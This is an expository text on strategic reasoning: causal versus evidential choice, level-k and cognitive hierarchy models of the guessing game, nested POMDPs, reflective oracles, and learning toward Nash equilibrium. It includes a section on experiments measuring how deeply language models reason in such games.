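Huttegger (2023) objects in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that red has stopped too soon. At the tie, x still exceeds y by ½, so red's choice still carries information that further reflection might uncover. Huttegger has the gap keep shrinking as long as one remains, whether or not the options tie. Red may lean towards giving at first, but the gap eventually falls below ½ and red starts to lean away from giving. Except from some extreme starting points, deliberation ends in the causal choice.

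Causal and evidential reasoners don't agree in every game. Skyrms describes a nice demon that has predicted which of two options an agent will take. The first option pays 1 and the second pays 2 if the prediction is correct, and both pay nothing otherwise. The agent is certain that the demon is right, and 90% confident of taking the first option. A causal reasoner values the first option at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, and so settles on the first. An evidential reasoner values the second at 2 throughout. Reflection can't resolve the disagreement, because the agent gives zero probability to a mistaken prediction and cannot coherently raise it. The $150 token trade is similar if both players are certain to match. An evidential reasoner gives, while a causal reasoner who starts at 0.5 ends up keeping.

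Huttegger also describes an agent for whom the gap remains open even in Newcomb's problem. The argument requires what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that a person's choice depends only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they accept. Some people believe that other influences also affect their choices, and that a predictor may know more about those influences than they do. Huttegger does not find this belief obviously irrational. For someone who holds it, x can stay well above y however long they reflect, and evidential reasoning may still lead them to give when causal reasoning would lead them to keep.

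## Reasoning a limited number of steps ahead

Most people think one or two steps ahead and then choose, rather than deliberating until their forecasts stop changing. A player can forecast their choices by starting with how someone would choose without thinking about the other player at all, then working out how someone would respond to that choice, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The regress ends because each forecast is about someone who reasons fewer steps ahead than the person making it.

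The simplest version is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. You use the levels only to predict what the other player will do, so step 4 of the plain causal procedure stays the same.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. John Maynard Keynes described something similar in 1936, when he compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

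In the guessing game's only Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0. Elimination leads there too, though only if it also removes weakly dominated options and runs for infinitely many rounds. Level-k reasoning stops sooner. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player names 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2, and a level-k player 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. (This ignores the small effect of a player's own number on the average.)

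A level-5 player expects everyone else to be at level 4, which is hard to believe of a roomful of people. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, have each player reply to a mixture of all the lower levels instead. Let f(h) be the true share of players who take h steps. A player who takes k steps believes that the share is

g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)) for h below k,

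and zero for h equal to k or more. Such a player knows the relative numbers of shallower thinkers but overlooks everyone else. For the true shares, Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. They chose it partly because each further step puts more strain on working memory, so ever fewer of those who reach one step should go on to the next.

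Suppose τ is 1.5. A player who takes two steps then believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and so names 26.7.

| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
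| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 | almost none |

As players take more steps, the level-k guesses fall towards 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off near 22.3. Cognitive hierarchy players who take many steps have a nearly correct picture of the whole group, so they guess close to two-thirds of its average, which is 22.3. A level-10 player in the same group would guess 0.9 and lose.

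### The $150 token trade

In the $150 token trade, a random level-0 player gives half the time, so a level-1 player keeps. A level-2 player expects the other to keep, so they keep too, as does everyone at a higher level. The cognitive hierarchy model leads to the same choice. With τ at 1.5, a player who takes two steps puts p at 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, below the 2/3 that would justify giving. Half of the players who take no steps give, about 11% of all players, and everyone else keeps.

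Both methods select one of the game's three equilibria, which Nash's theory could not do. Camerer and colleagues find that in any symmetric coordination game with two players and two options, everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning chooses the risk-dominant option. They add that people in experiments usually choose it too.

The cognitive hierarchy also explains why cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose cooperating yields 1 if everyone does it and nothing otherwise, while a safe option yields *x*. With one partner who chooses at random, cooperating is better on average if *x* is below ½. With two such partners, both cooperate only a quarter of the time, so *x* must be below ¼. In experiments, larger groups do settle on the safe option more often.

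### How far people reason

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game with 15 to 18 people each. The multiplier was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 German marks (about $13 at the time). After every round, Nagel wrote all the guesses and their average on the blackboard.

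With a multiplier of 2/3, the first-round average was 36.7. Nobody named 0, and only 6% named a number below 10. Almost half of the choices were close to the number reached by taking one or two steps down from 50, and at most a tenth were three or more steps down. The best choice was about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0 would have lost to someone who took two steps.

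The sessions with a multiplier of 4/3 help distinguish counting steps from eliminating options. No option is dominated in that game, so elimination removes nothing. Level-k reasoning still predicts specific choices, starting with 50 and 66.7, and the median choice was 66.

Players chose much lower numbers as they repeated the game. By the fourth round, the averages in the four sessions with a multiplier of 2/3 were between 3 and 17. The players were mostly reasoning as many steps ahead as before, but from a lower starting point. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps was still the most common depth.

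Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 groups that had played guessing games. The median was 1.3 and the mean 1.6. The estimates varied widely and included 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 to predict behaviour in a new game.

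That value also fits games in which people come close to equilibrium. Suppose many players decide at once whether to enter a market that has room for a fraction d of them. Entering pays 1 if there is room for all who enter and nothing otherwise, and staying out pays 0.5. A player who takes one step expects half of the others to enter, and so enters only if d is above 0.5. A player who takes two steps expects only 20% to enter when d is below 0.5 and 80% when it is above, and so enters if d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8. Players who take more steps enter when those who take fewer leave room, almost as if they moved later. Total entry therefore roughly follows d, as it does in experiments, although hardly anyone forecasts it accurately.

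The limited-step model fits behavior poorly in some games. In three games from an earlier experiment, many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of reasoning steps starting from random play leads to it.

### Whether depth is a fixed trait

Someone's level in one game may not predict their level in the next. Camerer and colleagues' estimate of τ at least doubled in one guessing game when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person, although the groups were small. People may reason at a low level because they can't think further, or because they can but expect their opponent to think fewer steps ahead.

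*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) distinguishes how many steps a person understands from the level at which they play. In its theory, people reason as if they stop when the next step would take more effort than it is worth, given the payoffs. The number of steps they complete sets the highest level they can play, but they may play at a lower one. For example, someone who understands five steps will still play at level 3 against an opponent who seems to be at level 2.

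Alaoui and Penta ran an experiment using a game in which each choice indicates a player's level of reasoning. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and each gets 10 extra if they name the same number. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20, a level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on down to 11. The experimenters divided the players by field of study or by score on a test, and told them which group their opponent came from. People played at higher levels when the bonus was larger and when they had reason to think the opponent was more sophisticated.

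This doesn't show whether the larger bonus made people think harder themselves or only made them expect more of their opponents. In a follow-up with 180 students, Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, used two methods to find out:

- **Tutorial.** Players learned how step-by-step reasoning works in the game, without hearing how people usually play, and then faced opponents who had not had the lesson. If only their beliefs about the opponents had kept them at a low level, the lesson should have changed nothing.
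- **Replacement.** A player with a large bonus faced a choice that someone else had made in a game where both bonuses were small. The opponent had no reason to think harder, or to expect the player to, so any change had to come from the player's own reasoning.

Many of the players reached the limit of their own reasoning when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated. Many also considered how much incentive the opponent had to think. The number of steps a person reasons ahead is therefore not fixed, at least in this game. A player predicting how far an opponent will reason should consider the stakes and what the opponent believes about that player.

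### Language models in guessing games

Several recent experiments put large language models in the place of the human players. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the guessing game that people had played in earlier studies, with 50 answers per model for each version. In Nagel's game with a multiplier of 2/3, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, compared with 36.7 for people. Against Nagel's players, 22 would have been close to the winning number and 2.8 would have lost badly, so a lower number can look more sophisticated without being a better forecast.

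Most of the models did adjust to a description of their opponents. Claude Sonnet's average was 8.5 against people who do well on a test of reflective thinking and 27.9 against people who do badly. But the models missed the dominant option in the two-player game. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 cannot lose. Against first-year students, the models' averages ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. (The students themselves had averaged 35.6.)

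Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models in 4,200 trials, varying only the description of the opponents. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but the evidence for that is thin, because describing the opponents as "AI models like you" instead of "other AI models" lowered the average guess by only about one point. The results do show that these models' guesses depend on who the opponent is. People's guesses do too. In the laboratory experiment *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people guessed lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them guessed 0.

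Not every study finds deep reasoning. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* puts its agents between level 0 and level 1, below most people. Size may explain part of the difference. When Alekseenko and colleagues compared Llama models in Nagel's game, the smallest averaged 53 and the largest 18. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) examined small Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round game where each player can contribute to a shared pot. People contribute less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and didn't drop in the last round. Teo concludes that a model's size sets its reasoning level and that the model does not revise its beliefs during a game. This may hold only for small models, since Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation collapses in the final round.

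The guessing game is so famous that a model may simply recall the published results. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore altered three known games and built a new one so that each depth of reasoning, up to nine or ten, leads to a different choice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9.

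When a description conveyed the opponent's level, three of the models made exactly the right choice in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%. When it erred, it had usually stopped one level short, although each best reply it worked out was correct. So these models can follow a chain of reasoning well beyond the two steps typical of people.

Working out the level from the opponent's behaviour was much harder for the models. Zhang and Sarkar gave them 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of a description. Even with the least noisy records, accuracy ranged from 81% to 91% in one game, 55% to 66% in another, 10% to 18% in a third and under 3% in the fourth. The models were right more often when they mentioned in their written reasoning that the opponent was reasoning about them.

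### Nested models over many time steps

So far, the agent at each level has made a single choice. An agent that deals with another over a long period also has to revise its forecast as it gets evidence, and consider how its own actions will change what the other expects. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended bounded reasoning to this case in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011).

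A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard way to describe planning under uncertainty. The agent acts over many time steps in a world it observes imperfectly. It keeps a probability for each state the world might be in, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected total payoff. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the other agent, including what that agent believes and wants. Those models may contain models of the first agent, and so on down to a fixed depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats the other as part of the environment.

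After each time step, the agent updates its beliefs as follows:

1. For each model of the other agent, work out what that agent would have done.
2. Work out what the other agent would then have observed, and how its beliefs would have changed.
3. Raise the probability of the models that fit one's own observations, and lower that of the rest.

Suppose red and green play the $150 token trade ten times, and red is sure that green treats red as a coin of unknown bias. Green estimates red's probability of giving as (number of gifts so far + 1) / (rounds so far + 2), and gives if this is above 2/3. Green's estimate starts at 1/2, so green keeps. If red gives every round, the estimate rises to 2/3 after the first round and 3/4 after the second, so green gives from the third round on. Red earns nothing in the first two rounds and $200 in each of the other eight, for a total of $1,600. Red would have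 earned $1,000 by always keeping. A causal decision maker can count this gain because red's gifts cause green to give later.

The computation this method requires grows quickly. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three sources of difficulty. First, the agent needs probabilities for every combination of a state of the world and a belief the other might hold, and there may be infinitely many combinations. Second, a plan has to cover every possible series of observations. With two options and two possible observations at each step, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three and about two billion for five. Third, nesting makes both problems worse. If red considers ten models of green, each containing ten models of red, each containing ten models of green, red has 1,111 planning problems to solve, including its own.

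*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) uses a random sample of states and models at every level of nesting instead of the full set. This reduces the computation they require, but the number of possible plans remains a problem.

### How the method fails

The fugitive at the three bridges shows that a wrong guess about the other player's level can be fatal. A level-0 fugitive takes the safe bridge, so a level-1 pursuer guards it. A level-2 fugitive therefore risks the rocks, so a level-3 pursuer waits there, and a level-4 fugitive goes back to the safe bridge. The level-2 fugitive has a 90% chance of surviving against a level-1 pursuer but no chance against a level-3 pursuer. Reasoning further ahead does not protect the fugitive, because a level-1 pursuer catches a level-4 fugitive at the safe bridge. The equilibrium mixture gives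 the fugitive about a 60% chance of surviving against either pursuer.

Past behaviour may not reveal a player's level, since the fugitive makes the same choice at levels 0 and 4. Zhang and Sarkar found this problem in a bargaining game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply language models reason. In a simple version, two players claim shares of a pool and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pool. Each player's best reply is to claim whatever the other leaves, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

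The choice of level 0 can decide the whole result. Camerer and colleagues call their random level 0 a "placeholder". In the $150 token trade, a random level 0 makes every higher level keep. But a naive player might as easily go for the largest sum in the table, the $200 from an exchange. Then level 0 and every higher level give. More steps can't correct a bad starting point here because, as Alaoui and Penta note, reasoning that starts at an equilibrium never leaves it. The 11-to-20 game avoids this problem, since 19 is the best reply both to someone who names 20 and to someone who chooses at random. A player in the $150 token trade needs some evidence of how unreflective people play it.

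No player in these theories expects the other to reason as many steps ahead as they do. A level-2 player believes they face a level-1 player who takes them for level 0. When two level-2 players meet, each underestimates the other and is sure that the other has underestimated them. This does no harm in the $150 token trade, where both correctly expect the other to keep, but it can be fatal at the bridges. Camerer and colleagues considered letting players recognise that others reason as many steps ahead as they do. That made the predictions less accurate in the five data sets they checked, and it required finding a fixed point at every step, which is the circular problem that counting steps was supposed to avoid.

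## Predicting an opponent who is predicting you

Counting steps avoids the circle only because each player assumes the other thinks less far ahead. Suppose neither assumes this. Ann and Bob each write a computer program to play one round of matching pennies, with Ann again winning if the coins match. Each program contains the other's complete code, and neither has any limit on time or memory. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that two programs can contain each other's code in this way. The programs use no random numbers, so each shows either heads or tails with certainty.

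### Why the two programs cannot both be right

The obvious way for Ann's program to predict Bob's is to run it. This works if Bob's program simply shows heads. But if Bob's program begins by running Ann's, then Ann's program runs a copy of Bob's, which runs a copy of Ann's, and so on, so neither program ever shows a coin.

A cleverer method would not help. If both programs predicted correctly and acted on their predictions, their choices would be best replies to each other. This is impossible in matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in definite choices.

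In a 1987 passage quoted in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), Binmore imagined machines that exchange full descriptions of their designs before they play. A machine that can run any program can then predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. Binmore called perfect rationality unattainable in this sense.

Extra computing power doesn't solve the problem if the opponent has it too. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever finish. With one, Ann's program could predict any ordinary program, but it could not, in general, predict another program with a halting oracle.

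### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it. A question consists of a program M and a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and asks whether the probability that M returns 1 is greater than *t*. M may toss coins and may put questions to the same oracle. If M is certain to finish and to return either 0 or 1, the oracle must meet two conditions:

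- If M returns 1 with probability greater than *t*, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than *t*, the oracle always answers 0.

When the probability is exactly *t*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

A version of the liar paradox shows why the oracle needs this freedom. A program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to return 1, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability ½, the program also returns 1 with probability ½, which is exactly the threshold, so the oracle breaks neither condition. No other probability works. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that the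 program returned 1 with probability 0.3.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet both conditions for every such question at once. They use an infinite-dimensional version of the fixed-point theorem that Nash used in his first proof that equilibria exist.

### A causal agent that asks one question

With such an oracle, a program can follow the plain causal procedure in a world that contains other programs like itself. For step 4, the agent has a model of the world into which it can insert either of its options, 0 or 1. The model may include other agents, whose programs are as ordinary a part of it as rocks or clouds. If the agent ran the model to see what each option leads to, it could end up in the loop again, so it does this instead:

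1. Rescale the payoffs so that they all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Write a query machine, a program that would work out the payoff *u*(1) from option 1 and the payoff *u*(0) from option 0, then return 1 with probability (*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2.
3. Ask the oracle whether the query machine returns 1 with probability greater than ½.
4. Take option 1 if the answer is 1, and option 0 if the answer is 0.

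The query machine is more likely than not to return 1 exactly when option 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the oracle's answer is always a best option. If the two options are equally good, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, but either answer is then a best option. The agent passes the query machine's code to the oracle without running it, so the agent always finishes. An agent with more than two options can test each new option against the best so far.

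In matching pennies, let option 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If Bob shows heads with probability *h*, heads is worth *h* to Ann and tails is worth 1 − *h*, so her query machine returns 1 with probability (2*h* − 1 + 1)/2 = *h*. She is asking whether Bob is more likely to show heads than tails. Bob's query machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*, where *a* is Ann's probability of showing heads. If the oracle always answered "heads" to Ann, it would have to answer "tails" to Bob, which would in turn require it to answer "tails" to Ann. The only consistent oracle gives each of them both answers equally often. Ann and Bob then play the game's Nash equilibrium, with the oracle supplying the randomness.

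The same holds in general. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the choices of such agents form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions for the questions they ask. Every reflective oracle therefore leads them to an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has some reflective oracle that leads to it. (They note that the oracle's conditions resemble the ratifiability test for causal decision makers.)

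The result formalizes Stalnaker's view that other agents' acts are just facts about an uncertain world. These agents apply the same procedure to everything in their surroundings, so they don't need the list of players that game theory normally starts with.

### The token trade with an oracle

The token trade fits this setup if its payoffs are divided by 300 and option 1 is keeping. If green gives, keeping is worth 1 to red and giving is worth 2/3. If green keeps, keeping is worth 1/3 and giving is worth 0. Keeping is worth 1/3 more either way, so red's query machine returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is above 1/2, so every reflective oracle must answer "keep". The oracle's ability to predict green makes no difference because keeping is the dominant option.

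In the $150 token trade, the probability depends on green.

| Game | Query machine returns "keep" if green gives | Query machine returns "keep" if green keeps | If green gives with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token trade | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| $150 token trade | 5/12 | 2/3 | 2/3 − p/4 |

The last figure is above ½ when p is below 2/3, the same threshold red had before. Three kinds of oracle are consistent. One answers "give" to both players, one answers "keep" to both, and one answers "give" to each with probability 2/3. An oracle that answered "give" to red and "keep" to green would violate the conditions, because red's query machine returns "keep" with probability 2/3 when green is certain to keep.

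The players avoid having to choose among equilibria only because the oracle's answers determine which one they reach. If it answers "keep" to both, each gets $100, and neither can move the pair to the equilibrium where each gets $200. The theory also assumes that both players consult the same oracle. If red consulted an oracle that led it to give, and green consulted one that led it to keep, red would get nothing.

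### What it would take to build one

No ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities, even to within 1/3. Suppose one could. Then a program D could estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question "Is D more likely than not to return 1?" and return 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. D always finishes and uses no randomness, so the oracle must give the correct answer every time. An estimate to within 1/3 is accurate enough for D to work out that answer and do the opposite, which is a contradiction. The liar program avoided contradiction because it asked the oracle and got a random reply, but D calculates the probabilities behind the reply, so its output isn't random.

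Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one reflective oracle is still limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge on the oracle's answers. Their program works through a list of all possible questions. At stage *k*, it looks for rough answers to the first *k* questions that show no inconsistency when every program in those questions runs for *k* steps. It then refines these answers and adds another question, going back to revise earlier answers if it gets stuck. It changes each answer substantially only a finite number of times, but it never indicates how close its current answers are to the oracle's.

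None of this is necessary for a single small game, because anyone who can find the equilibria of the $150 token trade already knows what the oracle could answer. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that, conversely, one can find consistent answers to a suitable finite set of questions by constructing a game and solving it for a Nash equilibrium. The oracle is therefore useful for showing that mutual prediction by causal decision makers is consistent, provided that some choices can be random, and not for finding equilibria faster.

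### Learning to predict over many rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can also use each other's past moves to forecast what the other will do. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied what happens when both players learn this way at once. Their players repeat the same game forever, care less about later payoffs than earlier ones, and see each other's moves. Each player knows their own payoffs, has private beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game, and chooses a best reply to those beliefs. After each round, the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

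The theorem also requires each player's beliefs to contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, which means they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Under these conditions, the players eventually predict each other's future moves accurately, and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

To see what the condition does, suppose red and green repeat the $150 token trade. Red starts with a probability of 999/1000 that green tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to give, and 1/1000 that green always gives. Each gift doubles the odds that green always gives. After nine straight gifts, the probability of "always gives" is about 34%, which brings red's p for the next round just above 2/3, so red starts giving in the tenth round. After twenty gifts, the probability is 99.9%. If red had instead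 started with a probability of zero for "always gives", p would have stayed at ½ however many gifts green made, and red would have kept forever, losing $50 a round.

The general argument is similar. If red starts by giving green's true strategy a probability *w*, then red assigns any series of moves at least *w* times its true probability. Poor forecasts lower the ratio of red's probability to the true probability round by round. Since this ratio can't fall below *w*, red's forecasts can't stay poor forever.

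A grain of truth is enough for learning, but it isn't always necessary. A player who treats the other as a coin of unknown bias, and estimates the bias from the number of gifts so far, may give zero probability to each exact value of the bias. The player will still learn to forecast a biased coin, because some probability lies close to the true value.

The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players approach. In the repeated token trade, both players giving forever can be an equilibrium, and both keeping forever is another. The players learn to predict only the moves that happen, so two players who always keep may never find out how the other would have responded to a gift.

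### The grain-of-truth problem

Green plays a best reply to green's beliefs, so red's beliefs contain a grain of truth only if red gives that best reply positive probability. For green's beliefs to contain one too, green must give positive probability to red's best reply to red's beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set the opponent is using.

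Leike and colleagues describe a small set of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the token trade, a player following one of these strategies gives until a certain round or until the other player keeps, and then keeps forever. One strategy has no such round, so its player gives until the other player keeps. A player who believes that the opponent is following a strategy in the set should give until the opponent seems likely to stop soon and then keep forever, which is also a strategy in the set. Two such players therefore either give forever or, after some round, both keep forever.

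Adding tit for tat, which gives in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, is enough to spoil this. Suppose red expects green to stop giving and so keeps once, but green gives in that round. Red may now conclude that green is probably playing tit for tat and go back to giving. No strategy in the enlarged set does this, so red's best reply lies outside the set that green considers possible.

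A set that contains only each player's part of one equilibrium meets the condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. At the other extreme, the set of all possible strategies is so large that no player can give every member a positive probability.

In 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar proved that a whole range of attempts must fail. His result covers repeated games such as matching pennies, though not the token trade or its $150 variant. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize it as four properties that no set of strategies can have together:

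- Each player learns to predict the other's choices.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set has a definite strategy that always picks an option to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has a reply in the set that is at least nearly best.

Repeated matching pennies shows why these conflict, through the same contradiction that arose between the two programs. Suppose Ann, who wins when the coins match, has a strategy S that is her best reply to her beliefs. A simple change to S gives Bob a strategy that always shows the opposite side from S. If Ann could learn to predict Bob's strategy, she would start matching it and win, but S never matches it. So either Ann can't learn to predict a simple variation on her own strategy, or S was not her best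 reply.

### A set of strategies that is large enough

The set that Leike and colleagues constructed in 2016 contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle. It includes all the strategies that ordinary programs can follow, tit for tat among them. The construction has three steps:

1. List all the programs that can consult the oracle. Some of them never finish on some inputs, so their probabilities of showing heads and tails add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability, which turns every program on the list into a complete strategy.
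2. Form a belief that gives each program on the list a positive probability, for instance a higher one to shorter programs. A program with access to the oracle can calculate the forecasts that follow from this belief.
3. Find a best reply to those forecasts by asking the oracle which option has the higher expected payoff, with a query machine like the one for single games. The best reply is then also a program that consults the oracle, so it is already on the list.

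The third step needs the oracle to handle ties. An ordinary program can estimate two expected payoffs more and more precisely, but if they are exactly equal, it will run forever without detecting the tie. In that case, the oracle returns either answer.

Nachbar's result doesn't apply to this set because the set lacks the third of the four properties. The set contains a contrary strategy, which in round *n* queries the oracle about what the *n*th program on the list is likely to do, and does the opposite. Any definite strategy in the set is on the list, so in at least one round it makes a choice that the contrary strategy would never make.

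The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another obstacle in 2001. If a tiny random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies, two options almost never have exactly the same expected payoff, so rational players almost never randomize. Players who don't randomize must either fail to predict each other or ignore a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' beliefs cover only a countable list of programs, which excludes arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle influences the players' expected payoffs enough to make them exactly equal. This answers the objection within the model, but it makes equilibrium depend on exact ties that a shared oracle has to produce.

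### Known games and unknown games

The 2016 paper dealt mainly with players who don't know what game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, say it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which each player knows the rules and their own payoffs. The later paper does both. It constructs a single strategy that gives every series of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the opponent's true strategy gives it, so the constructed strategy can serve as a player's belief about any opponent in the set. Players who hold this belief and choose best replies meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so their play approaches an equilibrium.

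In repeated matching pennies, if the players care almost entirely about the current round, each ends up showing heads about half the time. A player with fixed beliefs always has a best reply that doesn't randomize, but that reply may lie outside the set. The best replies within the set leave ties to the oracle, which breaks them at random.

Players who don't know the game can keep playing badly even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with two players who are repeating matching pennies without knowing it. The first shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Each could do much better against the other's routine, but each begins with a strong belief that any departure from their own will give them a payoff of zero forever. Neither departs, so they never discover that this belief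 is false.

Thompson sampling overcomes this by having a player pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. The player then updates the probabilities and picks again. The player eventually tries every hypothesis that stays plausible, including the hypothesis that departing from the routine is harmless. Wyeth and colleagues confirm that this strategy belongs to the set if the initial probabilities are suitably computable and sum to 1. If every player uses it in a computable game, the probability that a given player's strategy is within any fixed margin of a best reply approaches 1. The players need not know the game, or even that other players exist. A suitable limit-computable oracle exists, and using it makes the strategies limit-computable too.

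The guarantee gives little protection to a player in real danger, because it compares the player's strategy only with the best one available from the position already reached. If a departure led to a payoff of zero forever, a Thompson sampler who tried it would count as playing optimally from then on, since every option would be worth zero. A cautious player who never departs avoids that loss but sometimes misses an easy gain.

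The same method can handle a player who is unsure of their own future choices. Wyeth and colleagues construct an agent that predicts its own later moves along with everything else and chooses only its current move, which it picks to maximize expected payoff. The agent's strategy belongs to the same set of strategies, so its beliefs about itself can also contain a grain of truth.

How far this supports Nash equilibrium as a forecast depends on two assumptions. The first is that the players have long enough to learn. Wyeth and colleagues don't think equilibrium is a good guide for a player who is still learning. If an opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock, such a player may reasonably choose paper, as Kadane and Larkey would advise. The second assumption is that everyone consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify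 for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. For two strangers, then, the shared oracle replaces Aumann and Brandenburger's unexplained requirement that players know each other's conjectures with another unexplained requirement, that they share a way of settling ties and unfinished calculations.

### Networks that infer whom they are playing

Neural networks can learn to forecast an opponent without an oracle. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. This is the token trade with $100 subtracted from every payoff and the result divided by $100, where giving is cooperation and keeping is defection.

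Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learning network played half its games against another learning network and half against a random opponent. The random opponent gave with one of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn afresh from the full range between 0 and 1. The network had no information about which kind of opponent it faced except the moves so far, so it had to infer this during the game, without any change to its trained weights.

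The researchers tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to higher payoffs than expected. In the other, which they call predictive policy improvement, the network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the option with the higher simulated total payoff. This method is a practical approximation to embedded Bayesian agents, which treat their own choices as one more thing to predict.

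Networks trained by either method came to cooperate with each other, but two variations on the experiment ended in mutual defection. In the first, the networks trained only against other learning networks. In the second, they still met the random opponents, but were told at the start of each game which kind of opponent they had and, if it was random, its five probabilities.

Weis and colleagues use extortion to explain why more information about the opponent can destroy cooperation. For an example of extortion in the token trade, suppose red gives with probability 2/3 after any round in which green gave, and never gives after a round in which green kept. Green averages $100 by always keeping, about $117 by alternating, and about $133 by always giving. An adaptable green player therefore gives every time, and red averages about $233. Red gains this much only because green looks for the best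 reply. If green always kept, red would average $100.

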